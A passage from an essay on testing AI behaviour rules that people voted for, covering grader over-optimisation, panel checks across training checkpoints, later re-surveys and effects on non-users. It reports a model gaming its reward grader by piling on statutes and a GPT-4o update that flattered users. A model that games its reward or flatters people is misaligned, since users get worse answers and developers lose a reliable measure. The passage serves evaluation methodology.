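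For instance, 95 percent of a panel might approve a rule that the model should explain the law on assisted dying and mention the medical support available. The grader applying this rule gives slightly higher scores to answers that cite more statutes. Early in training this does no harm, because answers that cite the law tend to explain it better. With enough optimisation, the model answers a dying woman's simple question with two pages of legislation and a list of telephone numbers. Collecting more votes on the rule would not have prevented this, but collecting more examples of answers the panel considered good and bad might have.

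A developer can test for this by saving copies of the model at several stages of training and showing their answers, in random order, to a fresh panel. If the grader's scores keep rising while the panel's approval levels off or falls, training has gone too far, and the developer should return to an earlier copy or repair the grader. The developer has to keep the panel's judgements out of training, because once they become part of the reward they are another proxy, and the developer needs a new panel to test the model.

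### Asking again later

Someone who ranks sample answers is guessing which kind she would like over long use. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Few people would mark an answer down for a pleasant compliment in a single comparison, but the problem becomes clear after a month of hearing every plan praised.

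The last test is therefore to ask people again once they have experienced the behaviour. If approval has dropped, or if people now object to something nobody mentioned the first time, the original consensus rested on a poor prediction. For example, people who voted for frank answers about assisted dying might still approve in principle but say that the model raises the subject when they ask about pain relief. The rule would then have a defect that they did not foresee when they voted.

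Approval that holds steady is harder to interpret, because people get used to what they have. If a rule can safely vary between users, a developer could randomly give some users the new behaviour and others the old, then ask both groups what they think of each. If each group prefers the version it has been using, familiarity explains a good deal of the approval.

A model can also be replaced before people are surveyed about it. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 and retired its original versions from ChatGPT the following February. A survey a year after the vote would cover a different model, and probably a different rule document, so organisers need to keep the original questions, the text that people approved and a sample of the original model's answers.

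The testing should also cover people who don't use the AI model. If the model helped somebody find a stranger's home from a photograph, a survey of its users could easily miss the stranger.
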